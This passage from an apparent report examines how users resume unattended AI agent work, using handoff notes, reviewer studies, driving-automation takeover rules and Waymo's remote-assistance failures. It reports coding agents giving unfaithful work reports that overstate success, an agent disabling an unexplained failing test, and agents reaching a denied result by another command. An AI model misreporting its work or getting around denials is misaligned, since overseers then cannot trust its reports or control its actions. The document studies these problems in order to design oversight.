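where *n* is how many times she has called the goal to mind and *T* is the time since she formed it. Because *T* is under a square root, a goal that has waited four times as long needs twice as many uses to stay equally active. The formula suits intervals of up to a few tens of seconds, so it can't predict what she will remember after a night's sleep. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, confirmed that people resume more slowly after longer and more demanding interruptions, but they too tested interruptions of only up to a minute.

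According to the theory, a person can recall a faded goal only with the help of a cue, something in her surroundings or memory that she connects with the goal. She has to make that connection when she sets the work aside, and encounter the cue again when she returns.

An engineer who disables a test herself, meaning to re-enable it after repairing the copy script, may remember that plan when she next sees the disabled test. If an agent disabled the test, she has to work out what it intended, which is slower and may lead her to the wrong answer.

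The agent may also remove the cues an engineer would use to resume her work. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people in the middle of puzzles and found that they had more trouble recalling what they had been about to do if the visual cues changed during the interruption. An engineer who understood the login service when she left at six may have similar trouble if the agent has rewritten it by the time she returns. The comparison is only suggestive, since rewriting a service is a much bigger change than rearranging a simple puzzle.

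People use even a short warning to prepare. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues interrupted 17 people who were planning tank missions in a computer game. Eight of them saw a warning 8 seconds before each interruption, and the others saw none. Those who were warned thought aloud more about where they were in the task and what to do next, and they resumed faster, though the others caught up somewhat with practice. When an agent works unattended, its user can't prepare this way because she isn't there when the work stops, so the agent would have to do this preparation for her.

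A user who picks her own time to leave may still find it hard to return. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) describes a study of 4,910 tasks recorded by 17 professional developers. In those records, voluntary task switches did more harm than interruptions by others, though most of the 132 developers in an accompanying survey thought the opposite.

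Notes alone may not be enough for a programmer to resume an interrupted task. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes when they had to stop. In a laboratory experiment, programmers who also had an automatic display of what they had been doing succeeded twice as often as those who had only their notes. One version of the display summarised the programmer's activity, and the other listed it in order with snippets of the code. Both worked about equally well, but the programmers strongly preferred the ordered list.

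### How far knowing the goal helps

The engineer asked for the migration, so she knows its purpose, just as a driver knows where he is going. Users may therefore need much less context than any of these experiments suggest.

In the handover experiment, however, KC and Budathoki gave the second agents the full original task every time, and those with only the files still took about 2.4 times as many steps as those with the log. The engineer can know the purpose of the migration without knowing how far it has got, or that running the copy script again will undo 212 password changes. In Switch-SWE, the agents had received every requirement in the same conversation and still lost track of some.

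The user's knowledge of the goal gives her an advantage over a second agent in judging the first agent's choices. If company policy requires the shop to keep old accounts for ten years, she will see at once that the 2019 rule is wrong, but only after she finds it in a script she didn't write. A user's knowledge is therefore most useful when somebody has already listed the choices that depend on it.

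Her advantage also shrinks as she delegates more. A developer writing on slhck.info in July 2026 said he used to know nearly everything about his projects, but no longer does now that he runs several coding agents. When he returns to a task after two or three days, he may not remember every half-finished version or why he chose one direction over another.

### What to put in a handoff note

He solves this by having the agent write a handoff note that covers the goal, the work done, the important files, the current state and the next steps. He also asks for a list of "undocumented gotchas", meaning the constraints, dead ends and doubtful assumptions that the agent discovers but that are never recorded in the repository. He considers this list the most important part. He prefers these notes to the automatic summaries that coding agents make when a conversation grows too long, because he can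 read a note and question an assumption before the work continues.

KC and Budathoki's structured notes cover similar ground, with additional fields for how to undo the changes. For the migration, a good note might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move all customer accounts to the new database without interrupting sales. |
| Done | Copying has reached account 600,000. Login and newsletter have used the new database since 23:50. |
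| Not done | Accounts 600,001 to 1,000,000. Orders, billing and support still use the old database. |
| Tried and dropped | Copying each change automatically. Saving an order took 3 seconds instead of 0.2. |
| Assumption | The shop doesn't need accounts unused since 2019. I found no document that confirms this. |
| Outside the repository | Nightly backups have been off since 22:15. Switch them on in the hosting company's control panel. |
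| Failing check | The billing address test fails for 9,000 accounts. I disabled it and don't know the cause. |
| Danger | The copy script overwrites newer entries. Change this before running it again, or 212 customers will lose their new passwords. |
| Next step | Switch on the backups. Then decide about the accounts unused since 2019. |

She can read this note in a minute or two. Her general skill is now much more useful, because once she knows that the script overwrites newer entries, fixing it is routine work. She still has to investigate the 9,000 failing accounts, but she knows where to start.

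Software can fill in some of these fields more reliably than the agent can. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, a program copied the list of changed files and the last test command and its result from the log, so the agent couldn't misremember whether a test had passed. The model wrote only the parts that needed interpretation. Chang and colleagues' task record also separates what the user required, what a tool reported and what the agent claimed. The engineer would then see that "the shop doesn't need accounts unused since 2019" is the agent's claim. Returning users may still miss errors in an agent's account of its work.

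DeLine and Parnin's result suggests linking each entry to the log as well, so that she can see the order of events and the code involved without reading all 80,000 characters. But their participants were resuming their own work, and a list of events might mean less to someone who didn't do the work.

The agent also has to write the note in time. An agent can write one before it stops to ask for help, but it may not get the chance if it crashes or reaches its spending limit. The agent in the migration would have needed to update its note after each change and before it switched off the backups. The developer on slhck.info keeps his notes in the repository, where agents update them as they work. This takes little work because the notes can be short. KC and Budathoki's experiment limited them to 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words.

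### When a second agent can continue instead

When the context is hard to reconstruct, the engineer could start another agent to read the full log. The strongest models are much more capable than those that completed about a quarter of KC and Budathoki's unfinished tasks.

There is some evidence that a fresh agent can even do better than the one that did the work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild whole programs over many hours. On three hard tasks, they compared an agent that kept resuming its old conversation with a chain of new sessions, each starting with an empty conversation and the existing code. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks with both generations of OpenAI's models tested. On one task, a tool for displaying differences between files, the new sessions also finished clearly ahead with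 the later model. The agent with the long conversation tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

This result seems to conflict with KC and Budathoki's, since the new sessions did well without the history. They probably did well because the tasks came with a working copy of the program to be rebuilt. An agent could check its version by running both and comparing them, so it had little need of the earlier agent's reasons. It was in much the same position as the driver at the lane closure. A team can create a similar check by writing thorough tests before the agent starts. For the migration, a test could compare every account in the two databases, allowing for changes made since the switch. But it wouldn't reveal that the backups are off or settle whether to keep the accounts unused since 2019.

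Whether a second agent can continue also depends on why the first one stopped. The migration agent reached its spending limit, so the engineer can raise the limit and let an agent carry on from the note. If it had stopped because it couldn't find out whether the shop must keep its old accounts, a second agent would have stopped at the same place. The engineer would have to answer that question, and then either agent could do the rest.

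## How well returning users judge what an agent has done

A two-minute handoff note saves an engineer a morning's work only if it is accurate. If the agent lists the billing test as passed but ran it before its last change to the billing code, she would decide quickly and confidently based on a wrong understanding of the work. A tool can help users reconstruct context faster without making their understanding more accurate, so researchers have to measure time and accuracy separately.

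A returning user mostly sees descriptions of the agent's work, and a wrong description may look normal. A driver can also misread the road, but she keeps looking at it, so if she wrongly thinks the next lane is empty, she can still see the lorry there. Whether the returning user checks further depends largely on how confident she feels. Confidence is well calibrated if people are right more often when they feel surer.

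### Reading through an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

Participants in the study first ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

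In the next study, the researchers summarised finished runs in three formats. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a short text with linked evidence, and 65% from a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. The participants' reasons are more informative, as many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the process looked reasonable. A plan such as "Find the youth price, then multiply by four visits" is sensible even if the agent never found the price.

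The final study tested a view that linked the checklist to the agent's steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary list of steps and four with the new view. Half the answers were wrong.

| | List of steps | New view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

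The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either view, and that the gain came from accepting two more right answers. Participants therefore caught errors faster but caught no more of them, and they felt surer about the ones they missed. With so few participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

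The green check marks in the new view may explain the added confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden some of the difference between the views.

### Checks that could not reveal the mistake

People who do more than read an agent's work can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

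In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
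| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. More attempts failed at choosing what to check than at any other step, since many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own code. In five attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't understand what it meant.

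In 34 of the 43 attempts where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed each participant how their first three solutions had done. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly through practice, but average confidence hardly changed. Asking users "Are you sure?" before they approve the work would therefore stop few of these mistakes.

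Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller kind of judgement in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions (lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false) correctly described what a function does. The programmers correctly judged about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

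A short calculation shows how little such a review adds. Suppose 80% of an agent's assertions are correct. Programmers like these would accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so the share of accepted assertions that are correct would be

0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.51) ≈ 85%

The review would raise reliability from 80% to 85%, and about two-thirds of the assertions the programmers rejected would be fine.

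### Finding facts about a run

Better tools help people find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues tested a dashboard that shows an agent's run as a timeline, an activity feed, a list of files and a log of commands. Eight participants reviewed one run in the new dashboard and another in an existing dashboard, answering 14 or 15 questions about each. With the new dashboard, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. One very low score with the existing dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

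The answers were all in the record, and participants had guidance on where to look. The questions were about details such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced, so a user could answer them all correctly and still not know whether the agent did the right thing. Zhao and colleagues measured the effort needed to understand a run more than how soundly users then judged it.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, came closer to studying that judgement. Their tool shows which directions a research agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with it and found the work less demanding. But these are self-ratings, and people in the other experiments felt confident when they were wrong.

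### Three months of reviewing

All of these experiments were short. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for a term. The assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five of its past conversations and wrote comments on how it had behaved.

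The tutors found the work repetitive. They weren't sure how the assistant was supposed to behave, and they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. Despite practice, only one tutor's ratings of their own mastery rose between the fifth and ninth weeks. The researchers then revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments, and let tutors receive feedback on their reviews and share conversations with colleagues. After that, the ratings rose for all except one tutor, but most still doubted that their comments mattered.

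Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether the tutors judged the conversations correctly, so the study can't show that their reviews got worse. It does suggest that people need to find out whether their judgements were right. Someone who approves an agent's work each morning and never hears about the errors she missed has no reason to change how she checks.

### Would users who know the project do better?

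These results are poor, but they come mostly from people judging unfamiliar work in a laboratory, with little at stake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes. A shop's own engineer knows that refunds matter and would suffer if the totals were wrong.

Some evidence supports this objection. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six people were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact rates are uncertain. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single figure will apply to real projects.

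A user who knows the project still has to find out what happened during the run. Suh and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents in their own work, and all of them had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. Making sense of a run typically took them from half an hour to more than two hours. One researcher's runs lasted 5 to 30 minutes, but making sense of one took 30 minutes to an hour.

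Laboratory participants also have advantages that real users lack, since they know they are there to check and nothing else needs their attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy, and a user who returns from a meeting to six waiting agents is busy. The paper also cites interviews in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests. Familiar users probably catch more errors than the laboratory figures suggest, but none of these studies measured how many more.

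### Who should write the briefing

Agents usually write the reports on their own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. At that rate, a user who returns to three finished tasks would have about a 75% chance of receiving at least one such report.

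Some such claims are only miscounts that don't matter. But of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, Yang and colleagues found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version, which was still running. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of agent working time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

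Agents are poor judges of their own work even when they check it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents nearly always checked their results but missed nearly four in ten of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the work was right only about half the time, partly because the tasks were hard. If 80% of all the results had been right, about 90% of those that passed a check would have been. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents that solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks consistently overestimated their success.

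Some parts of an agent's report deserve more trust than others. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the record didn't support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a single codebase written entirely by AI, about 6% of the agents' checkable factual statements contained errors, a lower rate than for their explanations, diagnoses or proposed fixes. These samples are small or narrow, but they suggest that a user should be most sceptical of claims that something works.

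A separate program can check those claims. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The human labels they tested it against followed similar rules, so the results may overstate its accuracy.

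Failed runs often contain evidence that such a checker could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of the failed runs it covers contained earlier evidence against the error, and that in 88% of those, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it. But a checker can't detect a problem that left no trace in the record, and it can't determine whether the shop must keep accounts unused since 2019.

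The briefing should therefore come from more than one source. The agent should give its reasons and doubts, as in a good handoff note, and ordinary software should supply the facts. Before the user reads the briefing, a separate model should compare the agent's claims with those facts and mark any unsupported claims instead of quietly rewriting them.

### Evidence that fits the decision

Even an accurate briefing may not answer the question the user faces. In the customer migration, the engineer has several decisions to make, and each needs different evidence:

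| Decision | What the agent might report | Evidence that could show a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Switch orders to the new database | "All tests pass" | Recent orders that differ between the two databases |
| Leave out accounts unused since 2019 | "Inactive accounts skipped" | Skipped accounts with unpaid refunds, and the company's rule on keeping records |
| Move login back to the old database | "This change is reversible" | Customers who have changed their passwords since the switch |

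A returning user may need very little of the agent's log to make any one decision. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 3 of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Their tool shows the user the web pages behind the answer, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, she can see this and correct the search on the page. In a study with 14 participants, the tool reduced the time and effort of checking among tasks completed correctly.

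The tool chose its pages automatically and missed 14% of those that people had marked as necessary. It also starts from pages the agent visited, so if the agent never opened a site with cheaper flats, the user has to think of that site herself.

An alert and a summary can be enough to make a user receptive to a takeover request and get her to the keyboard, but not enough for her to decide well. The time budget also has to allow for checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A designer who set the budget by how quickly users usually answer would be basing it on people who miss things, much as the shortest takeover times on the road can come from startled drivers.

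A takeover request may make users more careful, because it shows that something has gone wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, users may check an agent's work more closely after a takeover request than after a message that the task is done, even when the work contains the same mistake.

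## What should happen when nobody answers

A user may be asleep, on a plane or ill when an agent asks her to take over, and even an accurate briefing is useless if she never opens it. The agent's half-finished work then has to wait, continue without her or be undone. Designers of driving automation face the same choice after an unanswered takeover request, and they still disagree about who is responsible for ending the drive safely.

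### Who stops the car

A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Depending on the fault, it may stop in its lane, leave the traffic lanes before stopping, or drive back to its depot. SAE International lets it briefly leave its operational design domain on the way, or drive more slowly than usual. Designers may prevent a passenger from taking over during this manoeuvre if that reduces the risk of a crash.

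At Level 3, where the person is responsible for the fallback, an automatic stop if the person doesn't respond for a long time is optional. J3016 calls it a failure mitigation strategy. The same function can stop the car when a catastrophic failure has disabled the driving system. SAE International classes it as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system.

Two human-factors researchers have argued that this leaves the definition of Level 3 incomplete. They analysed the 2016 edition of J3016, which they read as letting the system switch off some time after its request, whether or not anyone has taken the wheel. But a driver may not notice the request, may misread the situation, or may not know what to do. They compared four designs:

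| Request | If the driver says she can't | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| "Take over within *T* seconds" | No such option | System switches off and nobody drives |
| The same, but the system waits for her | No such option | System drives on and tries to stop safely |
| The same, with a right to refuse | System tries to stop safely | System switches off and nobody drives |
| "Take over now" | No such option | System switches off and nobody drives |

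Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit of an automatic stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected value of the simple request is

*a* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

and the value of the request that waits for her is

*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose one driver in a hundred fails to act in time, about the rate in the motorway example, and *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 100. The simple request is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, because the harm from the one unanswered request slightly outweighs the benefit of the other 99. The request that waits is worth 0.995. The request with a right to refuse would be worth about 0.49 if half of the silent drivers refused. "Take over now" comes last because fewer drivers manage it, and those who do may drive badly.

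The researchers concluded that the best design alerts the driver several seconds ahead and stops the car if she doesn't respond. SAE International's 2014 edition had described such a system, but it fits neither Level 3, where the person performs the fallback, nor Level 4, where the system doesn't expect an answer. The researchers proposed restoring it as a separate level, or rewriting Level 3 to let the system perform the fallback when the driver doesn't respond.

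Their ranking assumes that *p* is the same for the first three designs, which is doubtful. A driver who knows that the car will stop by itself may keep watching her film instead of taking over. In the example, this can't reverse the result, because the design that waits would be worth 0.5 even if no driver ever took over. If *p* is the same, the ranking holds as long as an automatic stop is better than a car without a driver.

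The UN regulation does require such a stop after an unanswered request, while the 2021 edition of J3016 still leaves it optional.

### Is a car stopped in a traffic lane safe?

People also disagree about how good the automatic stop has to be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that J3016's minimal risk condition makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the condition is whatever stop a system can manage in the circumstances, every system that can stop at all achieves it. A car that only ever stops in its lane would count as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear as a separate category, since its standard example has long been a car that stops but doesn't reliably reach the hard shoulder.

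Smith proposes splitting "minimal risk condition" into two terms. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving system. The *expected* one allows for the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be the best the system can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder, so the stop meets only the attainable standard and counts as a failure.

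On this account, a Level 4 system must reach the expected condition by itself, while a Level 3 system relies on the person to do so. Smith admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the car is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But under his proposal, a carmaker can't lower the standard by building a worse system.

### Advice from a distance

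A car can also request remote assistance when it cannot determine how to proceed. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant supplies a path around roadworks. If the assistant steered or braked, SAE International would call that remote driving.

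Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its remote assistance in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Its staff don't watch the cars. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence, and the request goes to an available staff member certified for that kind of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to what path the car should take around an obstacle.

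A Waymo car stays in control when it asks a remote assistant for advice, and the answer takes seconds on average. The car can reject the advice, and it settles the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. If it loses the connection, it looks for a place to pull over. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

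These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check the most important one. Senator Markey's office investigated seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and none would disclose how often its staff help its cars. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a car can do that only if it detects that the advice is bad. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

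### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where every driver stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

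According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including those going to the substation. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The two figures probably come from the same count. If so, some cars stalled several times and fewer than 1,500 were involved. Even so, there was about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed.

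A calculation with invented numbers shows how the wait for an answer can grow from seconds to nearly half an hour. Suppose 70 assistants spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can handle 8,400 an hour. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, which takes up 36% of the assistants' time. If 1,000 of those cars start sending ten requests an hour, the total rises to 12,000 and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour would wait about 26 minutes. The backlog would then grow more slowly, because a stopped car sends fewer new requests, but each car in the queue may be standing in a junction.

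Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings, another specialist, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate remote operations. According to another Stanford CIS post, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants might have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

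In Smith's terms, many of these cars probably reached their attainable minimal risk condition but not the expected one. A human driver would have taken turns at the dark junction or parked. Gridlock may have trapped some cars, but others could have stopped somewhere better, since Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request help less often. It began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also told city officials that it had changed how it prioritises problems, but declined to say how many assistants it has for each car or when it would increase its capacity.

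Stopped cars have caused trouble since then. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### One user instead of a control room

A robotaxi's remote assistant and an agent's user both give advice to a machine that keeps working, but under very different conditions:

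| | Robotaxi | Unattended software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Trained staff, day and night | The person who set the task |
| What they look at | The present scene | A summary of hours of work |
| Usual wait | Seconds | Minutes to hours |
| If nobody answers | The car pulls over if it can | Depends on the agent's default |

Waymo's assistants answer faster than the developers Long and colleagues interviewed because answering is their job and because most questions are about something in plain view. The staffing ratio doesn't explain the difference, since each assistant covers about 43 cars, while the developers mostly ran three agents.

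A company could set up a similar pool of people for its software agents, which might work for some requests. Someone who has never seen the shop's database can check that a copy exists before an agent deletes old records. The question about the 400 pairs of accounts would still have to wait for the developer. Like Waymo's assistants, the pool would be slowest when many agents got stuck for the same reason, such as an outage at a service they all use.

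### When an agent can simply stop

An agent's great advantage over a car is that it can often stop wherever it is. If a coding agent is rewriting a report generator in its own folder, its half-written files harm nobody, and they will be the same in a week. The time budget can be unlimited. But some work does not stay the same while it waits:

- **A two-part booking.** An agent has bought a non-refundable flight and is holding a hotel room for 30 minutes when the hotel asks for a bigger deposit than the user allowed. If she reads the question after lunch, she has a flight to a city with nowhere to stay.

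- **Rented machines.** An agent has rented powerful computers at $32 an hour to analyse some data, and stops to ask which results to keep. If the answer comes seven hours later, the question has cost $224.

- **A live outage.** A shop can't take payments, and the agent repairing the fault needs permission to restart the payment service. At five lost orders a minute, a night's silence costs 2,100 orders.

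- **Other agents.** An agent has locked a table of customers while it changes the layout. Three other agents need the table and have to stop too, as does the shop's own order system if it uses the same table.

In each case the agent did nothing wrong by asking, but it asked at a bad point in the task. Doing the steps in a different order would often prevent this. The booking agent could have reserved the flight and the room with free cancellation and settled the deposit before it paid for either.

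### What a safe pause requires

A pause can wait for an absent user if four things hold:

1. The agent has saved its work where another person or agent can find it, and a crash wouldn't destroy it.
2. Everything it has changed outside its own workspace is either complete or reversible.
3. No cost grows while the work waits, whether in money, lost orders or other people's time.
4. A message states the question, and any deadline, where the user will see it.

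The duplicate accounts can meet all four. Before it stops, the agent finishes or undoes the pair it is working on, saves the original records, lists the 400 uncertain pairs, and writes its question. The other cases need more:

| Case | What makes the pause unsafe | How the agent could make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part booking | An irreversible half, and a room that expires | Too late after the flight; ask before paying |
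| Rented machines | Growing charges | Save the results and shut the machines down |
| Live outage | Lost orders | Offer payment by invoice, if the shop can |
| Locked table | Other agents can't work | Undo the unfinished change and release the lock |

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the hosting company keeps copies of the database for seven days, the developer can undo a bad merge on the sixth day but not on the eighth. The agent's message should therefore give the date the copy will be deleted as a deadline, even though nothing else about the question is urgent.

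Pausing safely also costs money. Suppose that shutting down the rented machines and reloading the data later would cost $48. The agent should keep the machines running if the user is about to reply, and shut them down at once if she is away for the night. When it has no idea when she will reply, a standard result from computer science gives a good rule: keep the machines running until the charges reach $48, then shut them down. Here that takes an hour and a half. If she answers sooner, the agent has spent the least it could. If she answers later, it has spent $96, twice the $48 it would have spent had it known, and the rule never does worse than that. The agent can calculate the time limit from the hourly charge and the cost of shutting down, without predicting when the user will reply.

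Smith's distinction between attainable and expected conditions is useful here too. An agent that lacks permission to shut down the machines can only stop and leave them running, and it might truthfully report that it has paused. This is the attainable pause, whereas the expected pause includes turning the machines off. The difference means that whoever set up the agent gave it too little access or the wrong task. Defining a safe pause only as the agent having stopped would miss this problem, because every agent would meet that definition.

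An agent can also stop before it cleans up, as the migration agent did when it reached its spending limit with the backups off. In that case something outside the agent has to act, just as SAE International's failure mitigation strategy belongs to the vehicle, not the driving system. The hosting company can cap the charges for rented machines. A database can release a lock if the agent hasn't renewed it for ten minutes. A scheduled job can switch the backups on again every night, whatever the agent did.

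In the live outage, the agent may have no safe way to pause. If the shop can't take payments another way, every minute of waiting does harm, and only an on-call engineer or an agent with permission to act can end the outage.

### Choosing a default

An agent that hears nothing has four main options:

| Default after silence | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The pause is safe and nobody needs the result yet | A whole night passes without progress |
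| Refuse itself the action and try another way | A harmless alternative exists | The other way has the same harmful effect |
| Proceed on a guess | Mistakes are cheap and reversible | Nobody notices the wrong guess |
| Undo the unfinished part | Nobody has built on it yet | Work is lost, or the undoing does damage |

The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers to handle email, calendars and other chores, describes a setting for what to do when a command needs approval but no user interface is reachable. By default, OpenClaw denies the command. The owner can instead have it check the command against a list approved in advance, or choose "full", which, judging by its name, lets commands through.

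Checking the list when nobody answers helps only if the owner has set OpenClaw to ask about every command. She can then decide on every command herself when she is available and let the listed ones run when she isn't. If OpenClaw asks only about commands that aren't on the list, checking the list should block the same commands as denying everything, because no command that needs approval is on it.

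A request can also go unanswered when the interface is reachable. If the developer's phone is on his bedside table, the request may reach its screen at three in the morning and stay there until seven. An agent therefore also needs a time limit, after which it treats a delivered request as unanswered. The limit should depend on the work. It is 30 minutes for the hotel room and an hour and a half for the rented machines. For the duplicate accounts, it lasts as long as the copy of the original records exists.

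An agent that may not delete the old records might move on to the summary, which is useful. But it might also write a script that empties the table, which has the same effect and which nobody has denied. A denial is only reliable if it covers the result as well as the command, and software that compares commands with a list can't easily judge results.

Waymo's experience with flooded streets shows why neither proceeding nor waiting is always right. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, its cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked junctions, so Waymo paused service there. An agent's designer has an easier choice, because the agent can often test its guess on a copy of the data first.

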